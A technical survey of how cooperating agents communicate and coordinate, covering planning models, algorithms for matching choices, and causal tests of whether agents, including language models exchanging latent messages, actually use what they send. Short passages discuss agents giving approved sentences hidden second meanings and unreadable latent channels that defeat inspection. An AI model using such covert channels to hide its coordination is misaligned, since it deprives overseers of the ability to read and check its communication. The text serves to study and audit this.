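Hill and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate better when their messages include a prediction of their own behaviour. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the messages differed greatly in size and the agents that sent intention messages also had extra networks. An intention message had eight parts with eight possible symbols each, or 24 bits.

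Hill and colleagues tried larger learned messages, but nearly all of these attempts had success rates below 1%. Only a single symbol with two or three possible values worked reliably. So more capacity alone didn't help the simpler system, but they don't report testing an intention message limited to one bit. Chauhan and Bera's experiment with robot arms controls for capacity better, because both of its senders had the same four symbols.

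The silent agents' 0% success rate is also suspicious. Agents could sometimes succeed without messages by searching the grid and stopping at the first free goal they found, so the silent agents probably failed to learn a reasonable search. In an earlier test on a 6 × 6 grid with limited vision, replacing every learned message with a constant lowered success only from 31.9% to 30.3%.

Intention messages are not necessarily readable either. The designers chose the inputs to the network that produces the messages, but training for reward determined what the symbols meant. That training did not require messages to describe the plan accurately, so an inspector would still need to decode them.

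### When agents may misread each other

The agents discussed so far share a language. Agents from different developers may not, and even agents that share a vocabulary can mean different things by the same message. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because two teams used different units, one metric and one imperial.

Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment*, treat the meaning of a message as one more thing an agent is uncertain about. A translation τ gives the probability that a message σ in one agent's language means the same as a message σ′ in the other's. An agent can consider several translations and average over them:

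P(σ means σ′) = Σ_τ P(τ) × τ(σ, σ′)

The agent acts on its current interpretation, observes the result, and updates the probabilities of the translations.

For example, robot 1 announces that it is going to (0, 1) and will wait there. Robot 2 gives a 70% chance that the first number is the column and 30% that it is the row. On a two-by-two grid, the two readings name opposite corners. Robot 2 goes to the corner given by the column-first reading but doesn't find its partner. If that reading is right, robot 1 had a 60% chance of having arrived, so the probability of missing it was 0.4. If the reading is wrong, robot 2 was certain to miss it. Robot 2's confidence in the column-first reading falls to

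(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.48

If robot 1 fails to appear after another step, the probability falls to about 0.27. Unreliable moves slow the learning, because a meeting can fail even when robot 2 reads the message correctly. A message such as (0, 0) names the same square under both readings, so a successful meeting there would leave robot 2 just as uncertain about the order of the numbers.

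Goldman and colleagues show that under certain conditions, agents that update in this way converge on a shared interpretation. The method must start with a limited set of plausible meanings, and it assumes the agents already know how to act once they understand each other. The work covers simple languages for reporting observations and actions, not full natural language.

The agents also need some feedback about whether they understood correctly. In one of the study's examples, two agents control pumps and valves in a factory and can both see the team's reward. Like the robot waiting in a corner in the earlier example, a visible reward can carry signals outside the message channel. A designer who lets agents use this feedback to repair their language may therefore have to accept those signals or restrict the feedback to a test period.

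### When agents can talk only some of the time

In a Dec-POMDP-Com, an agent can always send a message if the team accepts the deduction from its reward. But real agents may lose contact when they move behind a hill or someone jams the signal. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) includes the opportunity to communicate in its model, the SDec-POMDP, by giving each agent a random waiting time until it can next share information. When the waiting time is zero, the agent adds its history to a shared record and can read the histories of all other connected agents. Disconnected agents act on their own histories.

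The waiting times can depend on the state and on what the agents do. For example, a robot might drive to higher ground to regain contact, and a planner can weigh the detour against the value of the information.

#### One model for several kinds of communication

If the agents are always connected, the model becomes the MPOMDP, the single-agent problem behind the full-communication benchmark. If they are never connected, it becomes an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Al-Husseini and colleagues also prove equivalences with models in which messages arrive after a fixed delay or have a cost. Finding the best plan remains NEXP-complete.

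The models are "equivalent" only in a limited sense. The proofs translate one model into another by adding information to the states and observations, and they show that a central controller can imitate any policy that partly connected agents could follow. But the controller can also follow policies those agents could not, and it earned more reward in most of the tests below. The result is useful mainly because it lets one planner handle several kinds of communication.

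#### An exact planner

The planner, called RS-SDA*, builds a policy one decision at a time. It assigns joint actions to histories that the agents will have shared and separate actions to histories that they won't. It gives each unfinished policy a score that never underestimates what the policy could achieve, and always extends the one with the highest score. When a complete policy has the highest score, no other policy can beat it. To save time, the planner merges histories whose differences don't affect the best decision.

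Al-Husseini and colleagues tested it on two-agent problems. The table compares the best values when the agents can never communicate, can communicate under the stated condition, or can always communicate.

| Problem (number of steps) | When the agents can share their histories | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (10) | With probability 0.75 if both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
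| Firefighting (5) | When both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing (4) | When both are in a marked area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers (6) | On the right-hand side of the grid | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers (6) | At or next to the same unfinished survey site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers (6) | At or next to the same unfinished drill site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
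| Medical evacuation (7) | When one vehicle has reached the patient or hospital and the other is one square away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Occasional contact recovers 92% of the difference between never and always communicating in the medical evacuation, and 43% in the tiger problem. The Mars results suggest that it matters a great deal where agents can talk. Contact at drill sites recovers almost the whole difference, probably because drilling needs both rovers at once. Contact at survey sites recovers about half of it over four steps but none over six.

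These problems are small, and the planner ran out of memory on the eight-step evacuation. The agents also share their entire histories whenever they connect, so the planner decides where they seek contact but not what they say.

Agents can learn something just from being connected. In the evacuation problem, the aircraft and the ship can talk only when one has arrived and the other is a square away. When the link opens, each therefore knows whether the other has arrived or is a square away, before either sends a message. An inspector who reads only the messages would miss this, so the log also needs to record when the agents were connected and the rule that determines when they can connect.

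## Guaranteeing matching choices when beliefs differ

Agents that exchange observations only some of the time hold different beliefs in between, so the joint actions that they choose separately may not match. A team might want three guarantees in this situation:

- All the agents choose the same joint action, which is action consistency.
- That joint action is the best one given everything that any of them has observed.
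- Each agent knows that the others will choose it.

A team can have some of these without the rest. Two robots that always meet at the bottom left choose the same joint action, and each knows what the other will do, but they go there even when their sensors show that another corner would be better. Two robots that guess may both pick the best joint action by luck, but neither knows what the other will do.

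### Agreeing on the wrong cell

*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) uses a task in which two agents search a grid for fires and try to reduce their uncertainty about which cells are burning. A version with two cells, R and D, is small enough to work through by hand. Both agents must inspect the same cell, and they should pick the more uncertain one, whose probability of fire is closer to 0.5. Before any readings, the probability of fire is 0.5 at R and 0.8 at D. Sensor readings are correct 75% of the time. Each agent has taken one reading of R and got "empty", but neither has told the other.

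One "empty" reading lowers the probability of fire at R to

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.25

and two lower it to

(0.25² × 0.5) / (0.25² × 0.5 + 0.75² × 0.5) = 0.1

Each agent knows only its own reading, so it compares 0.25 at R with 0.8 at D and picks R as the more uncertain cell. The agents agree, but on the wrong cell, because both readings together would put R at 0.1 and make D the more uncertain one.

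Each agent also knows that the other will pick R. Agent 1 can't see agent 2's reading, but it must be either "empty", which would put agent 2's probability for R at 0.25, or "fire", which would put it at 0.75. Both values are between 0.2 and 0.8, so agent 2 picks R either way. The agents therefore have the first and third guarantees but not the second.

### Why a lossy channel can't make agreement certain

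Exchanging the two readings would solve this problem if the messages were sure to arrive. If they might not, the agents can face the coordinated attack problem, an old thought experiment in computer science. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

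General A sends General B an order to attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether it arrived, so A waits for a confirmation. B sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived, so B can't be sure that A will attack. If A acknowledges the confirmation, A doesn't know whether the acknowledgment arrived. Each delivery adds one layer of knowledge, such as "A knows that B knows the plan". Common knowledge needs every layer, and a finite exchange supplies only some.

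No set of rules avoids this. Suppose the generals had rules under which neither ever attacks alone, but both attack if enough messages arrive. Consider the case in which they attack after the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last message delivered can't tell whether it arrived, because nothing came back afterwards, and so would still attack if the enemy had captured that messenger and all later ones. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver would have to attack too. They would then attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. So if the generals ever attack, they must also attack when no message arrives, which means they didn't need the messages.

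The generals can still make a lone attack unlikely. Suppose the enemy captures one messenger in ten. If A sends one messenger and attacks regardless, while B attacks only on receiving the order, they attack together 90% of the time. If A waits for B's confirmation before attacking, they attack together only 81% of the time, and B attacks alone 9% of the time. If A instead sends three messengers with the same order and attacks regardless, A attacks alone only 0.1% of the time.

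Designers of robot teams can likewise accept a small probability of disagreement, or assume that the channel never fails, which makes certainty possible again.

### Checking for agreement before sending anything

Even on a reliable channel, agents may want to send as little as possible. Kundu, Rafaeli and Indelman (2024), in *Multi-Robot Communication-Aware Cooperative Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs*, start from the fact that two robots can value the joint actions differently and still rank the same one first. Their algorithm VerifyAC checks whether this is so. It assumes that the robots know each other's sensors and past actions, but not all of each other's observations. Robot 1 proceeds as follows:

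1. It finds the best joint action, a, for its own belief.
2. It lists every sequence of observations that robot 2 may have made and not shared. For each one, it works out the belief that robot 2 would hold and checks that robot 2 would also choose a.
3. It lists every sequence that robot 1 itself may have observed, as far as robot 2 knows, and checks that it would have chosen a in each case.

If a comes first every time, robot 1 carries out its part of a. The third step is needed because robot 2 doesn't know what robot 1 observed. Without this step, robot 1 could be sure of robot 2's choice while robot 2 was still unsure of robot 1's.

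If a check fails, a second algorithm, EnforceAC, has the robot send some of its unshared observations. Both robots update their lists and check again. In the worst case, they share everything and so hold the same belief.

When the check succeeds, the agreement is common knowledge. Both robots build the lists in steps 2 and 3 from data that they already share, so each can reproduce the other's lists and knows that the other can too. This doesn't contradict the coordinated attack argument, because the robots know that their channel delivered the shared data. If an observation might have been lost, neither robot could be sure which lists the other was using.

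This certainty is possible only when the robots' private observations don't affect their choice. A robot that passes the check would have picked the same joint action whatever it had observed since the last exchange. For example, with cells R and D, each agent picks R after either reading.

A team could also ignore private observations from the start. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman describe a 2011 planner by Feng Wu, Shlomo Zilberstein and Xiaoping Chen that selects actions using only information the agents have in common. VerifyAC also ensures that the chosen action is best according to each robot's own belief. Kundu and colleagues contrast this guarantee with a team that always picks one fixed joint action, so its choices always match but can be arbitrarily bad.

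#### How well the check worked

In an extended version of the work, Kundu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated search for disaster victims. Two robots planned one move at a time for 200 steps, with sensors that were wrong 25% of the time. The table gives the range of averages over three kinds of starting belief.

| Method | Steps on which the robots disagreed (of 200) | One-way messages (of 400) | Running time in seconds |
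|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0 | 400 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Share nothing | 173–180 | 0 | 1.2–1.3 |
| EnforceAC | 0 | 238–250 | 13–18 |
| Relaxed EnforceAC, ε = 0.9 | 0–2 | 167–175 | 53–409 |

The extended version says that EnforceAC cut one-way messages by 40–60%, but these counts amount to a cut of 37.5–40.5%. The larger figure may partly reflect the share of messages the robots still sent, which was about 60%.

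Robots using EnforceAC disagreed only when the researchers blocked the channel. When it was blocked for 30 of the 200 steps, they disagreed on 16 steps on average, compared with 21 for robots that shared everything whenever they could. The EnforceAC figure varied a lot between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

The relaxed version adds up the probabilities of the observations that favour joint action a, rather than requiring every possible observation to favour it. Robot 1 goes ahead if, in both step 2 and step 3, a either is the most probable choice or has a probability above a threshold, 1 − ε. This saves messages but takes more computing, because the number of histories the robots have to consider grows exponentially the longer they go without sharing. With two possible readings per step, ten unshared steps give 1,024 sequences.

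If ε is below 0.5, the relaxed rule should never lead to disagreement. An action with more than half the probability is the most probable one, so only one action can pass, apart from ties. Both robots also calculate the same probabilities. Consistent with this, the simulations produced no disagreements at ε = 0.3 when the channel was open.

The guarantee was much weaker on camera data recorded by real robots. At ε = 0.2, the robots disagreed in 24% of planning sessions, compared with 38% when they shared nothing, and they transferred only 18% less visual data than robots that shared everything. Camera observations have too many possible values to list, so the robots estimated the probabilities from samples. Two robots that draw different samples can reach different conclusions, which probably explains the disagreements.

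### Aiming for the choice that pooled data would favour

VerifyAC would approve the wrong cell in the fire example. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's algorithm, Dec-OAC-POMDP-OL, tries to find the best joint action given both agents' data, although neither agent has all of it.

Agent 1 lists what agent 2 may have observed, and finds the best joint action for each resulting set of pooled data. If h₁ is agent 1's local history, the probability that a is best is

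P(a is best | h₁) = Σ P(z | h₁)

where the sum runs over every possible set of agent 2's observations z that would make a the best joint action when pooled with h₁.

In the example, agent 1 puts the probability of fire at R at 0.25, so the probability that agent 2 also read "empty" is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. In that case, D is the best cell. Otherwise, with probability 0.375, agent 2 read "fire". The two readings then cancel out, the probability of fire at R returns to 0.5, and R is the best cell.

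The agent picks the action most likely to be best if the probability that it is best is above 1 − ε, and otherwise it communicates. With ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the agents exchange readings. With ε = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6, and agent 1 picks D without sending anything.

Agent 1 then has to predict what agent 2 will choose. For each reading agent 2 may have, agent 1 repeats the whole calculation from agent 2's side, including agent 2's uncertainty about agent 1's reading. If agent 2 read "empty", it reasons as agent 1 did and picks D. If agent 2 read "fire", there is a 0.625 probability that agent 1 did too, which would put R at 0.9 and again make D the right cell. Agent 2 therefore picks D in both cases.

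| The two readings of R | Fire at R with readings pooled | Right cell | Choice under VerifyAC | Choice under Dec-OAC, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "empty" | 0.1 | D | R | D |
| One of each | 0.5 | R | R | D |
| Both "fire" | 0.9 | D | R | D |

The agents are now certain to agree, and they are right 62.5% of the time rather than 37.5%. Both know that each of them has already taken a reading of R, and their choice depends on that fact but still not on what the readings were.

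The selection rule depends on how likely an action is to be best, but not on the size of the possible gains or losses. Suppose action a is best with probability 0.7, in which case it beats action b by one point, and otherwise loses to b by ten points. With ε = 0.4, the agent picks a, although b would earn 2.3 points more on average.

#### Sharing data after the choice

Once the agents have settled on a joint action, they may still gain from sharing data. Agent 1 compares the performance it expects from the action given its own data with the performance it would expect given each possible set of pooled data. It averages the absolute difference and divides by the absolute value of the performance it expects given its own data. If the result is above a second threshold, δ, the agents share. The printed definition reverses this inequality, but the reported runs follow the rule described here.

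In the example, agent 1 can measure its uncertainty in bits, where a cell at 0.5 has 1 bit. On its own data, it has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about R. Adding agent 2's reading would change this to either 0.47 bits or 1 bit. The change averages 0.28 bits, about 22% of the 1.31 bits agent 1 expects to remain across the two cells after both agents inspect D. With δ = 0.15, the agents would share their readings.

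### Are the two guarantees independent?

Agent 1 now has a probability that a is best and a probability that agent 2 will choose a. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply these probabilities in Lemma 4.5 to get the probability that both are true. They describe the guarantees as independent, since either can hold without the other. But multiplying the probabilities requires statistical independence, which they don't prove.

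In general, the two events are dependent. Agent 1 knows its own data, so both the best choice and agent 2's choice depend on the same unknown, agent 2's unshared data. Suppose the prior probability of fire is 0.6 at R and 0.9 at D, and agent 1 read "fire" at R. If agent 2 also read "fire" there, the probability of fire at R rises to 0.93 and D is the right cell. If agent 2 read "empty", the probability returns to 0.6 and R is the right cell. Agent 1 assigns a probability of 0.66 to agent 2 having read "fire".

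With ε = 0.4, agent 2 picks D after reading "fire". After reading "empty", it picks R, which is then the right cell whatever agent 1 read. So agent 2 picks D exactly when D is right. The probability that D is right and agent 2 picks it is 0.66, but the lemma gives 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.43.

The product can also be too high. If a is best with probability 0.8 and agent 2 chooses it with probability 0.8, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, but the lemma gives 0.64. If the two probabilities are p and q, the lemma overstates the guarantee by at most (1 − p)(1 − q), which is small when both are high. There is no error if either probability is 1, so guarantees of certainty are unaffected. Agent 1 can avoid the error by adding up the probabilities of the cases in which a is best and agent 2 chooses it, since it already works through agent 2's possible data.

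The formulas also leave out what an agent could learn from silence. In the changed example with ε = 0.3, an agent that read "fire" would communicate, because 0.66 is below the threshold of 0.7. An agent that read "empty" is sure of R and sends nothing. If agent 1 hears nothing, it can therefore choose R, because it can conclude that agent 2 read "empty". As with the blocked corridor earlier, an inspector would have to know the sending rule to see why agent 1 chose R.

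### Results in the fire-detection task

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman first tested the algorithm on a two-by-two grid, in a situation chosen to show how the methods differ. As in the two-cell example, each agent had one unshared "empty" reading of the right-hand cell. Scores measure the remaining uncertainty, so scores closer to zero are better. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Method | Score on agent 1's data | Score on agent 2's data | Score on pooled data |
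|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with all the data | −1.31 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| No communication | −1.53 | −1.55 | −1.37 |
| Relaxed VerifyAC, ε = 0.3 | −1.53 | −1.55 | −1.37 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.15 | −1.55 | −1.56 | −1.31 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05 | −1.36 | −1.37 | −1.31 |

Dec-OAC picked the same cell as the planner with all the data, while the other two methods picked the wrong one. With δ = 0.15, the agents didn't share their readings, so each was left slightly more uncertain than if both had inspected the wrong cell. The benefit of picking the right cell appears only when someone pools the data. With δ = 0.05, the agents did share their readings, and their own scores came close to the pooled score.

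The second test used a four-by-four grid, with two unshared readings per agent and four planning sessions. These are averages over 75 runs.

| Method | Sessions with disagreement | Communication | Score on agent 1's data | Score on agent 2's data | Score on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with all the data | 0% | 100% | −7.44 | −7.44 | −7.44 |
| No communication | 50% | 0% | −7.95 | −8.18 | −7.57 |
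| Relaxed VerifyAC, ε = 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.89 | −7.93 | −7.55 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.89 | −8.08 | −7.45 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.76 | −7.81 | −7.42 |

With ε = 0.8, the threshold is only 0.2, so the guarantee is weak. The agents disagreed in a quarter of the sessions, as often as with relaxed VerifyAC. For the same amount of communication, Dec-OAC's pooled score was 0.10 better, but the reported spread of each score was more than 0.4. The test is therefore only weak evidence of an improvement.

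The algorithm handles two agents and assumes that shared data arrives instantly and without errors. It makes open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions that don't respond to later observations. The planner with all the data also makes open-loop plans, so its score can fall short of the full-communication benchmark.

Larger problems would also take far more computation. To predict agent 2's choice, agent 1 has to consider every pair of histories the two agents may have. If each agent has ten unshared steps with two possible readings per step, there are about a million pairs. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman show how to reuse some calculations when the reward depends only on the state, but this doesn't reduce the number of pairs.

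### Plans that include announcements

The algorithms above use messages when a check fails, whereas in epistemic planning an announcement is an action in the plan like any other. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Anne, who wants to lend Bob her apartment while she is away. She could leave the key under the doormat for Bob to take when he arrives. He could then open the door, but he has no reason to look under the mat, so Anne has to add a phone call to the plan.

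The model lists the possible worlds and records which of them each agent can't tell apart. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every world that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world that can be reached from the actual one by a chain of steps, each between two worlds that at least one agent can't tell apart. Different steps can involve different agents.

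Before the call, Bob doesn't know whether the key is under the mat. To predict what he will do, Anne takes his perspective and considers both possibilities. Looking under the mat fails in one of them, so Bob can't be sure it will work, and Anne can't expect him to try. The call rules out the possibility that the key isn't there.

Anne's plan is sound only if each agent, when its turn comes, knows that its action is possible and will lead towards the goal. Once Bob knows where the key is, he can work out that he should take it and open the door, so Anne doesn't have to tell him to.

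This approach deals with what agents know for certain, whereas the fire-detection agents work with probabilities. Its agents also act one at a time instead of choosing joint actions. If Anne's call is sure to get through, the key's location becomes common knowledge immediately. If the call could fail without her noticing, she could not be sure that Bob would look under the mat.

#### Deadlocks and loops

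Two agents can each make a sound plan and still fail to coordinate, because nothing settles whose plan they follow. Suppose a crate in the middle of a corridor has to reach either end. Robot 1 can only push it right, and robot 2 can only push it left. If each robot prefers the plan in which the other does the work, both wait forever. If each prefers to do the work itself, robot 1 pushes the crate one step right, robot 2 pushes it back, and they may repeat this indefinitely.

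The loop would end if both robots had a rule to always choose the shortest plan. After the first push, one end is closer, so both would choose it. This works only if both robots use the rule.

### Strategies for partners whose choice is unknown

Agents from different developers may follow different rules, and even agents with identical rules can get stuck. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow junctions and in parking lots. In the paper's simplest example, two robots stand between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. The robots choose at the same time and succeed if one goes left and the other goes right.

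Both robots know that the admissible joint actions are (left, right) and (right, left). An action is rational if some choice by the partner would make the pair admissible. An action is robust if the pair would be admissible whatever rational action the partner chose. If the left bay could hold two robots, going left would be robust, and either robot could guarantee success by itself. With room for only one in each bay, neither robot has a robust action, because the other might choose the same bay.

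Another problem is that identical robots in the same situation always choose the same bay if they follow the same fixed rule. A rule such as "take the bay that the other robot doesn't take" would solve both problems, but each robot would have to know the other's choice before making its own.

Qi and colleagues therefore give each robot an opinion, a number that changes during a short period before it acts. A robot whose opinion is zero or positive goes left, and one whose opinion is negative goes right. Robot 1's opinion z₁ changes at the rate

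dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂))

and robot 2's follows the same equation with the numbers swapped. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the second term pushes the robots' opinions apart, while the first keeps them from growing without limit. If robot 2 has settled on the left bay, with an opinion near 1, robot 1's opinion moves towards −1 wherever it started. If both are undecided, a small difference between them grows quickly. A difference of one in a million becomes large in about one unit of time. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and the robots go to different bays.

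The equation can only amplify an existing difference. If the two opinions start exactly equal, they stay equal, and both robots choose the same bay. Small errors in sensors and motors would normally make physical robots' opinions differ, but two copies of a deterministic program might need a source of random numbers.

The robots also need to know each other's opinions. In the idealised version, they send each other their opinions as numbers. An engineer could log and read these messages easily, because the sign of each number indicates which bay the robot currently favours. In the version without communication, each robot estimates the other's opinion from its behaviour, which doesn't suit a team that must coordinate only through messages.

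Qi and colleagues report that in three case studies their strategy coordinated with every partner willing to carry out one of the admissible joint behaviours. The guarantee covers two agents that see the same state and know each other's past actions. It allows for differences in the agents' preferences, but not for differences in what they have observed, which led the fire-detection agents to the wrong cell.

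## Whether readable messages show how the agents coordinate

Even a complete log of plain-language messages may not explain why the agents' actions fit together. Suppose robot 1 sends "The left corridor is blocked" and robot 2 takes the right one. The log would look the same whether robot 2 acted on the warning, saw the blockage itself, goes right after any message, or always goes right.

An engineer can tell most of these cases apart by rerunning the situation with a different message. The table assumes that robot 2 goes left by default.

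| Why robot 2 went right | What it does with no message | What it does if told "The right corridor is blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| It always goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| It saw the blockage itself | Goes right | Goes right |
| It goes right after any message | Goes left | Goes right |
| It used the content of the warning | Goes left | Goes left |

The engineer can remove the message to test whether robot 2 needed one, or change it to test whether robot 2 used the content. Neither test distinguishes a robot that always goes right from one that saw the blockage, so the engineer also has to change what robot 2 can see. Agents that share a private convention can also give an approved sentence a second meaning, so robot 2 may have acted on a different meaning from the one the engineer reads.

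### Testing whether agents use messages

In 2019, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where the message depends on what the sender knows, from positive listening, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. They showed that common measures can detect signalling even when the receiver ignores every message (recounted in Zhang and Emu, 2026, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*). In the corridor example, robot 1 signals if it reports truthfully, whatever robot 2 does.

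Another test asks whether the team's score falls when the engineer swaps the message for one from a different case. This matters because a receiver can react to messages without benefiting from them, for example by switching between two equally good corridors. If U is the average score, then

value of having the message = U(real message) − U(no message)

value of its content = U(real message) − U(message from another case)

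The receiver's own information has to stay the same in every run.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on text in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One language model drafted an answer, and a second, which had its own evidence such as retrieved passages or a database layout, gave the final answer. The researchers hid the draft from the second model, showed it, or reversed its conclusion, using five receiving models and five sets of questions.

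In 2,667 cases, the receiver could answer correctly from its evidence alone. Seeing the draft made it give a wrong answer in 297 of these cases (11.1%). The rate was 32% for the worst combination of receiver and questions. The researchers audited 82 of these changes and found that in 77, the receiver had adopted the exact wrong answer in the draft. Chance explains little of this, since on the database questions one receiver abandoned 17 correct answers after seeing the draft, compared with two with the same number of attempts but no draft.

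Reversing a correct conclusion lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations, and correcting a wrong one raised it. When the researchers changed only the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations. So the receivers sometimes responded to the conclusion alone, but the surrounding reasoning added to the effect.

In one case, the receiver cited the correct evidence and then gave the draft's wrong answer. Someone inspecting the log would also need the run without the draft to see what had changed the answer. Telling receivers to prioritize their evidence did not reduce the problem. Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy on the database questions by 10.9 points, but removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, so a designer would first need a way to detect the wrong ones.

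### A causal audit of latent messages

In their July 2026 audit, Zhang and Emu apply such tests to latent communication between language models, using LatentMAS, a method that Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Each agent repeatedly feeds its last internal state back into itself instead of writing words, then passes the next agent its key-value cache, the stored numbers that a model uses to refer back to earlier input. Only the last agent writes text.

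Zhang and Emu intervened at the boundary between sender and receiver, after the sender had finished a message and before the receiver took it in. They left everything else about the receiver unchanged and compared four settings:

- the real message;
- no message;
- a message of similar length that the sender had produced for another problem;
- a message that the receiver produced itself with the same amount of computation.

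These settings support five measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The real message and a fact about the sender | Whether the message encodes that fact, such as whether the sender's answer is correct |
| Positive listening | The real message and none | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | The real message and another problem's | Whether the receiver's predictions depend on which message it gets |
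| Content-attributable gain | The real message and another problem's | Whether content about this problem improves the score |
| Self-substitution gap | The real message and the receiver's own | Whether a separate agent improves the score |

A message's total effect on the score is the effect of a message from another problem plus the content-attributable gain. The table gives these effects in percentage points for two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge of science questions, and MATH-500 of competition mathematics.

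| Task and model | Problems | Total effect | Effect of another problem's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

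On GSM8K, receiving a message about another problem lowered the smaller model's score by about six points, and receiving the right content recovered about five. Both effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they nearly cancel, so the total effect of messages looks small. On MATH-500, messages raised the larger model's score by ten points, but messages about other problems raised it by eight. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the receiver learned anything about the problem from the sender.

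The self-substitution gap was also ten points for the larger model on MATH-500, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 20. Zhang and Emu take this as a sign that a separate agent can add value. But the figures also imply that the receiver's own message did no better than no message, and about eight points worse than the sender's message about a different problem. The sender's work on the problem therefore seems to account for less than half of the gap. The test used only 40 problems and one run, so a larger one could change this result.

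#### Channels whose content matters

Content mattered much more in an October 2026 experiment by Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. Diffusion language models revise a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question and exchanged numerical messages while forming their answers. The receiving agent answered correctly 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the real messages and 46.8% with messages from a different question.

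In another task, one agent knew which of ten codes the team needed, and the other had the table of codes. The success rate was 9.8% without messages and 100% with them. When the researchers changed an entry in the table, the receiver gave the new entry every time. They could therefore show that it used the content, without having to translate the numbers into words. They trained these channels separately for each task, while LatentMAS uses no extra training. This may explain part of the difference from Zhang and Emu's results.

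The number of messages was a poor guide to how well the agents coordinated. On the science questions, agents scored 87.8% with a single exchange just before the answer, seven points higher than with four exchanges along the way. On the code task, they scored only 10.8% with a single late exchange, because the agent with the table needed the request before it could look up the code.

#### Using the tests on text

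All five measures can work for text, since an engineer can remove a message, replace it or have the receiver write its own. Signalling is often easier to check in text, because a person can compare a statement directly with the sender's observations, which learned symbols don't allow. For example, the codes Chauhan and Bera's robots learned failed with partners from other training runs.

Swapping text between cases needs more care because a receiver may notice that a message is about a different problem and react to the mismatch. The test then measures more than the loss of the right content. It is better to swap messages between cases with the same question, or to change a single fact or conclusion, as Gong and colleagues did. An engineer can also restore the original message one sentence at a time to find which part changes the receiver's action. Zhang and Emu propose the same procedure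 for the components of a latent message.

### What requiring text costs

If latent messages work much better than text, requiring readable messages will mean giving up a lot of performance. Zou and colleagues tested teams of agents on nine sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and coding questions. The teams used the same models and roles but communicated in different ways.

| Team | Average accuracy gain of latent messages over text | Speed relative to text | Reduction in output tokens |
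|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents in a chain | 2.8% | 4 times as fast | 70.8% |
| Specialists and a summariser | 4.6% | 4.3 times as fast | 83.7% |

The paper also reports a 14.6% gain over a single model, rather than over a team that uses text. The accuracy advantage of latent messages over text varied between tasks. In the chain, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% with latent messages and 75.0% with text on medical questions, but 74.6% and 69.5% on one of the coding tests. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with latent messages than with text on GSM8K.

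In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one agent sent a plan to a second, which carried out simulated household tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter receiver, the success rate on familiar tasks was 70.5% with latent messages, 64.3% with text and 62.1% with no messages. Fine-tuning the receiver on complete written plans raised the text result to 67.1%. On a mathematics test, a similarly fine-tuned receiver scored 38.4% with text, compared with 36.9% with latent messages.

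Du and colleagues also replaced the latent messages with ones from another task, which lowered the success rate on household tasks to 61.4%. This suggests that the receiver used the messages' content. But they had trained the receiver to respond differently to matching and mismatched messages, so the training may account for some of its sensitivity.

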